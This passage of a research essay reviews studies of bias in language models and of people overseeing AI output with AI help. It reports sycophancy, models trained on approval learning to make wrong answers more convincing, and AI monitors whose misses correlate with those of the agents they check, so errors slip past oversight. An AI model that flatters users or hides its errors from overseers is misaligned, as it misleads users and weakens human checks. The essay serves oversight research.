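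A model may copy the behaviour that a warning describes. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 a series of coin tosses that could win $6 or lose various amounts. From each model's choices they estimated λ, the weight it gave to a loss relative to an equal gain:

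$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{\text{smallest loss refused}} + \frac{6}{\text{largest loss accepted}}\right)$$

A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ of 1.35. With nothing to read, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, close to weighting losses and gains equally. Its λ rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that put people's λ at 1.96, and was 1.04 after it read an abstract that reported a λ of 1.07. Qwen2.5's λ moved in the same direction, but much less.

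Yechiam and Tarabeih put the papers in the prompt, so their experiment doesn't show that models acquired loss aversion from papers in their training data. The prompt also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been predicting what the people in the papers would do. But Yechiam and Tarabeih left that instruction out of another experiment, and the models there copied the choices of people in an invented study, as readily when the study had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. A company that adds a guide to cognitive biases to its assistant's instructions should therefore check that the guide doesn't make the assistant more biased.

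### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set good consequences against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this bias held whether or not acting would break a rule.

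Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found the same bias. They also found that most models, unlike people, were biased toward answering "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

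Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 with this training had strong biases, but the version without it and a third version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

In a larger test, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026, *OMIT the Action*) found big differences between models. They wrote 218 dilemmas, each in two versions in which doing nothing led to opposite results. In one version, for example, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked to; in the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. They counted a model as biased if it chose to do nothing in both versions.

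| Model | Did nothing in both versions |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% |

Within each family, the larger model was less biased. But doing nothing always meant answering "no", so these rates combine the two biases that Cheung and colleagues had separated. Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas likely to produce omission bias. The average rate was 30% in that set and about 17% in random samples of all their dilemmas. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both versions 23% of the time.

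Newer models may be more likely to recommend action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on the dilemma about switching a runaway train to another track. GPT-4o advised switching the train in 41.5% of 1,000 requests and o1-mini in 99.2%. But such figures can depend on small details of the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers.

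The effect of omission bias on oversight depends on what happens by default. If an agent's command waits for approval, an assistant that favours inaction will tend to hold it back. If the command runs unless someone stops it, the same assistant will tend to let it through. A developer can test for this by asking the assistant both "Should I allow this command?" and "Should I block this command?" If it answers "no" to both, its advice is unusable.

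### Training on approval

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. This method rewards answers that people approve of, which are usually but not always true.

Suppose a user states a mistaken view, and the people rating the chatbot's answers notice the mistake 40% of the time. They prefer an answer that corrects the user when they notice and one that agrees when they don't, so agreement wins 60% of the comparisons. If the chatbot can't tell which mistakes the raters will notice, it gets the most approval by agreeing every time, so training on these ratings turns a modest preference into constant agreement.

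Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five leading assistants of the time. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that models trained to predict people's choices sometimes rated the sycophantic answer higher.

Some newer models are much less affected by a user's opinion. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models search small collections of documents to answer questions about fictional people and events. In some trials the user offered a wrong guess, said they were unsure and asked the model to check it. The guess cut accuracy by about 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 44 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Claude Sonnet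 5 or Claude Opus 5.

The GPT-5.6 models went wrong mostly when searching. When the user guessed wrong, they were much less likely to retrieve a document that contradicted the guess. In the 66 trials where Sol opened such a document, it never gave the user's guess as its answer. The search tool matched keywords, so a search that included the guessed name would favour documents about that name. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from sycophancy and how much from copying the user's wording into the search.

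Opus 5 resisted the user's guess, but the order of the search results affected its answers. With two conflicting documents on the first page, it gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the document supporting that answer came first. The models could search or open a document only three times per question. In the 58 trials where the document supporting the wrong answer came first and Opus 5 opened the one supporting the right answer, it never gave the wrong answer.

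Xiao and Yu also tried a version of consider-the-opposite, telling the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. This raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by about 10, even though MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence.

#### Why agreement strengthens confirmation bias

A developer who thinks a directory holds only cache files is likely to word their question about it to reflect that belief. If the assistant then agrees, the developer may count its answer as a second opinion, even though it partly repeats their own. By Bayes' rule, the developer should multiply their prior odds of being right by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the assistant agrees if they are right divided by the probability that it agrees if they are wrong.

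Suppose the developer is 70% sure of their view. If an assistant agrees with 90% of correct views and 10% of wrong ones, its agreement makes the odds that the developer is right nine times as high, which should raise their confidence to about 95%. A sycophantic assistant might agree with 95% of correct views and 80% of wrong ones, so its agreement should raise their confidence only to about 73%. A developer who mistakes a sycophantic assistant for the first kind will be too confident and have less reason to open the directory.

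An assistant can strengthen a wrong view without stating anything false, by selecting only the true points that support it. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning. One precaution is to ask neutral questions, such as "What is in this directory?", rather than "This is just cache, right?", which gives the assistant an opinion to agree with.

#### Wrong answers that sound better

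Training on approval can also make wrong answers harder to recognise. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so training tends to remove those errors and leave the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and raters would notice 50 of them. If training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 55 remain, and an overseer as perceptive as the raters will notice only 5. The share of errors the overseer notices has fallen from 50% to about 9%, although the overseer's judgment is no worse and the model makes fewer mistakes.

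A model can also learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, using answers from before and after the model was trained on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

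The developers had not asked for deceptive answers, and the training was standard. But the time limit matters, because someone with an hour to run the code might not be fooled. A developer approving dozens of commands, though, has far less than three minutes for each.

### From the assistant to the person

An assistant's bias matters less if it doesn't influence people. Maier told PsyPost that he and his colleagues had not tested whether the models' moral advice influences users. Other experiments have tested whether people pick up biases from AI in simpler tasks.

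Overseers often read a summary of what an agent did instead of the full record, so slanted summaries are a particular concern. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which Abeer Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people to read either product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

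The researchers chose summaries that drastically changed a review's tone, for example from negative to positive. Only 26.5% of all the summaries changed the sentiment of the original. If those had all shifted decisions as strongly as the chosen ones and in the same direction, and the rest had no effect, the average effect would be about 8 points. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, were also small or old. The experiment shows that a slanted summary can change a decision, but not how often summaries from current models do so.

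#### After the AI is gone

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistake when they no longer have the AI. In three experiments, volunteers classified images of invented tissue samples in a simulated medical task. Some received suggestions from an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of sample. These volunteers made the same mistake more often than volunteers who worked without the AI, and they kept making it after the suggestions stopped.

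This goes beyond accepting wrong advice, because the volunteers no longer had any advice to accept. Switching off a biased assistant may therefore not restore the overseer's earlier judgment. However, the volunteers did the unaided task soon after the assisted one, so the experiments don't show how long the mistake would last. The volunteers also had no prior knowledge to weigh against the AI's suggestions, because the disease was invented, whereas an experienced pathologist would have some.

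#### Feedback loops

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias can pass from people to an AI and then to other people. Their experiments involved 1,401 people. In one, participants glimpsed sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked happier or sadder on average. The sets were evenly balanced, but participants chose "sadder" about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. When new participants saw the algorithm's answers and could change their own, their share of "sadder" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%.

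The algorithm exaggerated the bias for much the same reason as the chatbot that always agrees. If people call a certain kind of picture sad 53% of the time and nothing else in the picture predicts their answer, an algorithm matches them most often by calling it sad every time. Interacting with other people did not amplify the bias in the same way, partly because those people's answers were less consistently biased and partly because participants treated an AI's answers differently from a person's. Participants often didn't realize how much the AI had influenced them.

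The influence can also be helpful, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. But bias could keep growing if a company trains its next model on the decisions of overseers who used the last one. A model trained on answers from the face experiment would learn from people who answered "sadder" 56% of the time instead of 53%, and it might exaggerate that larger bias. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the algorithm on the second group's answers, so it is unknown how much further the bias would grow, if at all.

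People aren't affected by every change an AI makes to what they read, and AI models are poor at predicting which changes will matter. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) recruited 179 US Republicans to read opinion headlines from a liberal news channel. An AI had replaced emotive words with milder ones in some of the headlines. This had no effect on how much readers trusted the headlines, but six OpenAI models simulating the same readers all responded to the change. A company therefore can't rely on simulated users to tell whether its assistant's slant will influence real ones.

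### Ten judges, one assistant

Institutions often use several judges so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the outcome. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but less well if they tend to be wrong on the same cases, which statisticians call correlated error. Suppose n judges each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and have variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the average of their estimates is

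$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

If ten judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average is 0.1σ², a tenth of one judge's. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.55σ², about what 1.8 independent judges would give. Adding more judges barely helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.5σ², which two independent judges would achieve. A bias that pushes every judge in the same direction is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

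A shared assistant creates this correlation. Suppose ten judges start with independent errors, and each then moves 44% of the way towards the same AI estimate, as the pathology experts did on average. If the AI's errors are independent of the judges' and have the same variance, each judge's error variance becomes 0.56²σ² + 0.44²σ². The second term comes from the AI's error, which all the judges now share, so ρ rises from 0 to about 0.38.

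| | Error variance of one judge | Error variance of the ten judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.00σ² | 0.10σ² |
| Shared assistant | 0.51σ² | 0.22σ² |

Every judge has become more accurate, yet the panel's error variance has more than doubled. If an experiment tested the judges one at a time, the assistant would appear to help. This panel would benefit only if the AI's error variance were below about 0.35σ². Real judges usually share some errors already, so the AI would reduce their independence less. The panel could also preserve its independence by recording every judge's estimate before anyone sees the AI's, then counting the AI as an eleventh judge.

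#### An assistant that resembles the agent

The same problem arises when an assistant checks an AI system similar to itself. Suppose an agent fails to recognise 10% of dangerous commands, and an assistant would also miss 10%. If m is this miss rate and φ is the correlation between the two systems' misses, the share of dangerous commands that both miss is

$$m^2 + \varphi\,m(1-m)$$

If the agent and the assistant each miss 10% of dangerous commands and their misses are unrelated, 1% of dangerous commands get past both. If their misses are correlated at φ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both. At φ = 1, 10% do, because the assistant catches nothing that the agent missed. An overseer who sees the two systems agree may assume their misses are unrelated when they are strongly correlated.

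Language models tend to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the assistant from a different company may therefore help less than an overseer hopes.

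Giving the AI reviewer different information may help more than using a model from a different company. A copy of the agent's own model could find the backup if it opened the directory, while another company's model could easily repeat the agent's mistake if it saw only the name "cache". Giving the reviewer the agent's explanation could make matters worse, since Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that AI systems checking code for security flaws accepted false assurances more readily than false alarms.

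A company can estimate the overlap by taking mistakes its agent really made and counting how many the assistant flags. Planted errors are less useful for this. Researchers planted the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, so the automated check's 89% doesn't show how often it would block commands that the agent had wrongly judged safe.

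## Experiments on people checking AI output with AI help

An AI agent may be far more capable with databases than the developer who approves its commands. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Many researchers hope that AI help can solve it, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The developer may not understand the backup system, but if an assistant identifies one file as the only copy of last night's data, they can check that themselves.

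Researchers test this idea by giving participants questions that experts can answer, an AI model often can, and the participants mostly can't. The participants stand in for overseers, and their answers are checked against the experts'. The researchers look for complementarity, where a person with an AI assistant is more accurate than either alone. If the person with the assistant is no more accurate than the AI alone, the institution could do as well by accepting whatever the AI says.

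### The average result

People working with AI don't often outperform both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured all three. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers many more experiments and reports much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effects, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 across the 171 effects that allowed the comparison.

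Comparing a person-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Suppose a person and an AI are both truly 80% accurate, but in a short experiment one happens to score 78% and the other 82%. The pair then has to beat 82% instead of 80%. But this can't explain much of the shortfall when one is far more accurate than the other.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that when people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, and scalable oversight is about cases where the AI is better. The type of task also matters. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reports that combinations did well at creating content. But an overseer mostly makes decisions, and on decision tasks the combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

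One possible remedy is to let people learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments and found that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Experiments that included this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Overseers often don't get this feedback at work. For example, the developer may not learn that a deletion was a mistake until somebody needs the backup.

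### Knowing when to defer

An influential early experiment, run by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had a much better result. People questioned a language model before answering general-knowledge questions and questions about long stories, and on both they did better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

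Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for the general-knowledge results. People may have just answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

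That strategy can beat both parties without anyone judging the model's reasoning. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share p of those, the pair's advantage over the model is

$$k\,(1-p)$$

If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and a model gets 75% of those right, the person raises the model's overall accuracy by 7.5 percentage points by correcting the rest. If the model improves to 98% on those questions, the person adds only 0.6 points. The person catches no mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer.

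The message counts are weak evidence that people used this strategy, because people probably ask more about hard questions. The strategy also can't explain the results on stories. Participants had five minutes, which wasn't enough time to read a whole story, so they had few answers of their own to rely on. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories.

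Some newer experiments suggest that people can add more than stored knowledge. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, and did better than they did unaided even on questions the AI could not solve. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people on question-answering teams answered just over a third of the questions correctly by themselves. With AI teammates they reached 81.7%, compared with about 75% for the best AI on each team. But only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so people contributed mainly by choosing well between the two, which doesn't help when both AIs make the same mistake.

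### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment on subjects that few participants knew. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants went through the same steps every time:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
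2. They read an answer, with reasons, from gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4. They knew that it was right most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools.
5. They gave a final estimate.

At step 2, about half the participants also received six research questions, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. In one Lojban problem, they had to choose a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The model suggested looking up the verb in each translation, because one seemed to mean "cry" and the other "scream".

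Participants with these guidelines got 73% of the answers right, and participants without them got 74%. The model was right on 75% of the questions. Someone who accepted all of the model's answers without doing any research would have scored at least as well as the average participant, who was asked to spend up to 16 hours researching.

The research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up nothing against an answer. Suppose someone is 75% sure of the model's answer, and a search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the search finds no problem, their confidence should rise to

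$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 81\%$$

But in the 30% of cases where the search does expose the error, their confidence should drop sharply, so their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%. If the average rises instead, that suggests people mistook a weak search for a strong one. One participant followed all the research prompts on a medical question, found nothing that disputed the AI's answer, and decided that it must be right.

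Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems fair, although people's confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

The guidelines were mediocre. For the 12 questions the model had answered incorrectly, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. A model that can't identify its own errors has trouble helping others find them. Money doesn't seem to have solved the problem either, since the guidelines still didn't help the second group of recruits, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

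The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Reading the AI's answer first may have helped the weakest participants and held back the best ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the group had only ten people and was recruited separately from the main experiment, but it would be worth testing before giving every overseer the same assistant.

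### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also do the research and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Participants judged whether each sentence was accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers.

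The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual participants working alone were right on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, so Jain and colleagues concentrated on those. They compared a group that had no help with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work. Each group had about 72 people. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The approximate figure is calculated from the others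 in its row.

| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The formula for assisted accuracy combines the first two columns into the third. For people who saw only evidence, this gives 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 ≈ 73.3.

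Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did about 16 points worse than they would have alone. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotes were real text from web pages, so they could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. People also had to reach a conclusion themselves, which is the aim of cognitive forcing.

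Selecting quotes seems to have mattered, since people who saw only raw search results did barely better than people with no help (68.7%). But the result for evidence is not very certain, because with nine kinds of help tested, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would look this good even if none worked.

The claim that evidence does no harm when the AI is wrong also has a gap. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when its verdict was wrong, but its evidence may have been good in many of those cases. They did not separately test cases where the search for evidence went wrong. For example, a list of a directory's contents would help the developer even if the assistant had misjudged the directory, but not if the list left out the backup.

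### Sending people only the uncertain cases

The choice of which cases people review can matter as much as the information they are shown. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used people's answers for the other 280 sentences. To make those answers more reliable, they collected several for each sentence and took the majority vote.

With evidence from the AI, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which is 24 points better than the AI. Those sentences make up only 14.6% of the full set, though, so the overall gain is

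$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (84.5 - 60.5) \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

This takes overall accuracy from 87.7% to about 91.2%, which matches the 91.3% Jain and colleagues report, apart from rounding. Majorities of people without AI help were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences (the same figure appears in the table by coincidence), giving an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Both arrangements were more accurate than the AI alone, which was more accurate than the people overall on this task, so the people and the AI complemented each other.

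Even perfect reviewers could have raised the total to only 93.5%, because nobody checked the sentences the AI was confident about. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences and about 125 were in the unchecked ones. Those 125 made up roughly three quarters of the errors that remained at the end.

This is a serious limitation for oversight, because if the AI is confidently wrong about something dangerous, no reviewer will see the error. Sending people only the uncertain cases uses their time efficiently if all errors are about equally harmful. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

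### When the reviewers had more practice

In a third round of experiments by Jain and colleagues, the benefit of evidence disappeared. The participants came from the same pool as before but had more experience of fact-checking by then. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals working without help were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence made no significant difference. The fullest display, which combined evidence, reasoning, a verdict and the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

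This also casts some doubt on the 91.3%. Some of the people who produced that figure had taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the unassisted people who produced the 89.3% did the task earlier. In the third round, routing the uncertain sentences to unassisted people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Practice might therefore account for about half of the two points that evidence appeared to add, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it could have contributed.

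Practised participants may have learned to find good evidence themselves and so gained little from the assistant's quotes, or the less able participants may have stopped taking part. Either way, an employer who tests an assistant on new recruits could misjudge how much it will help experienced staff. Paying for accuracy had a similar effect in a smaller test. People who could earn a bonus did not benefit significantly from the evidence, and they still relied too much on the display with reasoning and a verdict.

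### Harder questions and a newer model

Fact-checking suits this kind of help because the evidence is often on the web. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested a much wider range of problems with GPT-5-mini. Its 1,886 questions included questions about graduate-level science, long stories, and records in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

Xu and colleagues tested routing on 952 questions. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from unassisted people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending uncertain questions to people raised overall accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. They estimated that they had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may be due to chance.

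People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions to give to people. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is discouraging because deception is one of the things people most need to catch.

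Xu and colleagues also tested AI help on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. Correct suggestions account for about 6.6 of the 9.9 points gained, after weighting by how often the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did no worse than they would have done alone, so this isn't over-reliance by the definition used here, although Xu and colleagues describe it that way. But people weren't much better at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount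 the second, even when the second was right.

In another form of help, the AI assistant split each question into smaller ones and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This seemed to work on some factual and reading tasks but did not help with detecting deception. When a conversation was about gardening, the assistant asked about gardening and never about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that decides what the overseer looks at can therefore leave out the question that matters.

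Still, people and the AI noticed different things. In records of possible sabotage, people picked up on behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. If confidence can't be used to choose between their answers, one alternative is to pool them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI systems beat either kind alone, because people and AI made different errors. Pooling separate judgments doesn't make their errors more correlated, but it takes more work than routing, since somebody has to judge every case.

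### Debate between AIs

Debate is a proposed method for helping people judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested having two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and reply to each other over several rounds, after which a human judge chooses between them. This applies the consider-the-opposite technique, with an AI making the opposing case. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. For example, if one copy argued that the developer's directory was safe to delete, the other would only have to point to the backup.

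Debate worked well in an early test with human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that they could not read but the debaters could quote. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser. With AI debaters, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing from a single AI adviser. The AIs used fewer than half as many quotes as the human debaters and often repeated them. Perhaps debate helps largely because it gives the judge evidence, in which case the number and quality of the quotes would matter more than the argument.

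Two of the experiments described above also included one-round versions of debate. When Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's case for each verdict side by side, accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. People did not over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit when it was right. The display had twice as much text as any other, so many people may have ignored it.

Recchia and colleagues got a slightly better result in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, and did better than those who only chatted on questions the model got wrong.

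The largest recent test with human judges looks more encouraging at first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim for three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

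The judges in the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. The published percentages imply that this group had 92 judges. With that many, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the group's final nine-point lead over the single-adviser group could also be due to chance.

Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further. Individual judges were also more reliable when confident. Those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, although they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A company could use reported confidence to decide which judgments need a second opinion.

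The single adviser is easy to beat in most of these experiments because the researchers make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant usually argues for its own best answer, so people who simply accept its advice will often do well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any scalable oversight method had beaten this kind of advice. Debate might still be valuable if an AI were trying to deceive its overseer, because a single adviser could not then be trusted to argue for the truth. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which debate and the other oversight methods tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

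### Trained reviewers with a case file

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or freelancers working outside their own fields. Experts have more knowledge to check an AI's answer against, so they might catch more of its mistakes, but they might also benefit less from the help, as the practised fact-checkers did. The age of the models also matters. A model from late 2026 would write better research questions than gpt-4-0613 and find better evidence than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it would also leave people fewer and probably subtler mistakes to catch.

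*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to professional work. Law students checked whether the paperwork in debt cases met the legal requirements for a court to rule for the creditor when the defendant hasn't responded. After 80 minutes of training, 66 students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. About half had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it gave a verdict and a short explanation, with quotes that the student could view in the original file.

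Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. The table's last two columns give their sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from the published rates.

| Type of flaw | Help | Flawed cases rejected | Sound cases rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars the judgment (11 cases) | None | 73% | 18% | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| | Assistant | 82% | 9% | 2.26 | 0.21 |
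| Reduces the sum (18 cases) | None | 61% | 7% | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| | Assistant | 94% | 9% | 2.90 | −0.11 |
| Needs correcting (44 cases) | None | 86% | 31% | 1.58 | −0.29 |
| | Assistant | 89% | 18% | 2.14 | −0.16 |

Sensitivity rose for every type of flaw, so the students weren't just rejecting more cases. But the numbers are small. For flaws that bar a judgment, the hit rate rose because of one extra case, and most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections.

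This assistant gave verdicts, which had led the fact-checkers to over-rely on AI. The students over-relied on its verdicts too, but only in a few cases per requirement, and they caught most of its mistakes. One likely reason is that the assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so its verdicts misled people far less often than those of an AI that was right 60.5% of the time. The answers were also in a file of about 55 pages, where a student could check a quoted date or balance in seconds.

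The students with the assistant scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that AI help can make trained reviewers more accurate, but not whether reviewers with AI help are more accurate than the AI alone.

The court seems to need the help more than the students did. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, 6 had flaws that should have barred a judgment, but the court had rejected none on these grounds. Its staff have about four minutes per case, less than half the students' limit. The assistant might therefore help them more, unless they are so rushed that they accept its verdicts without opening the quotes.

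## What happens to judgment after months of AI assistance

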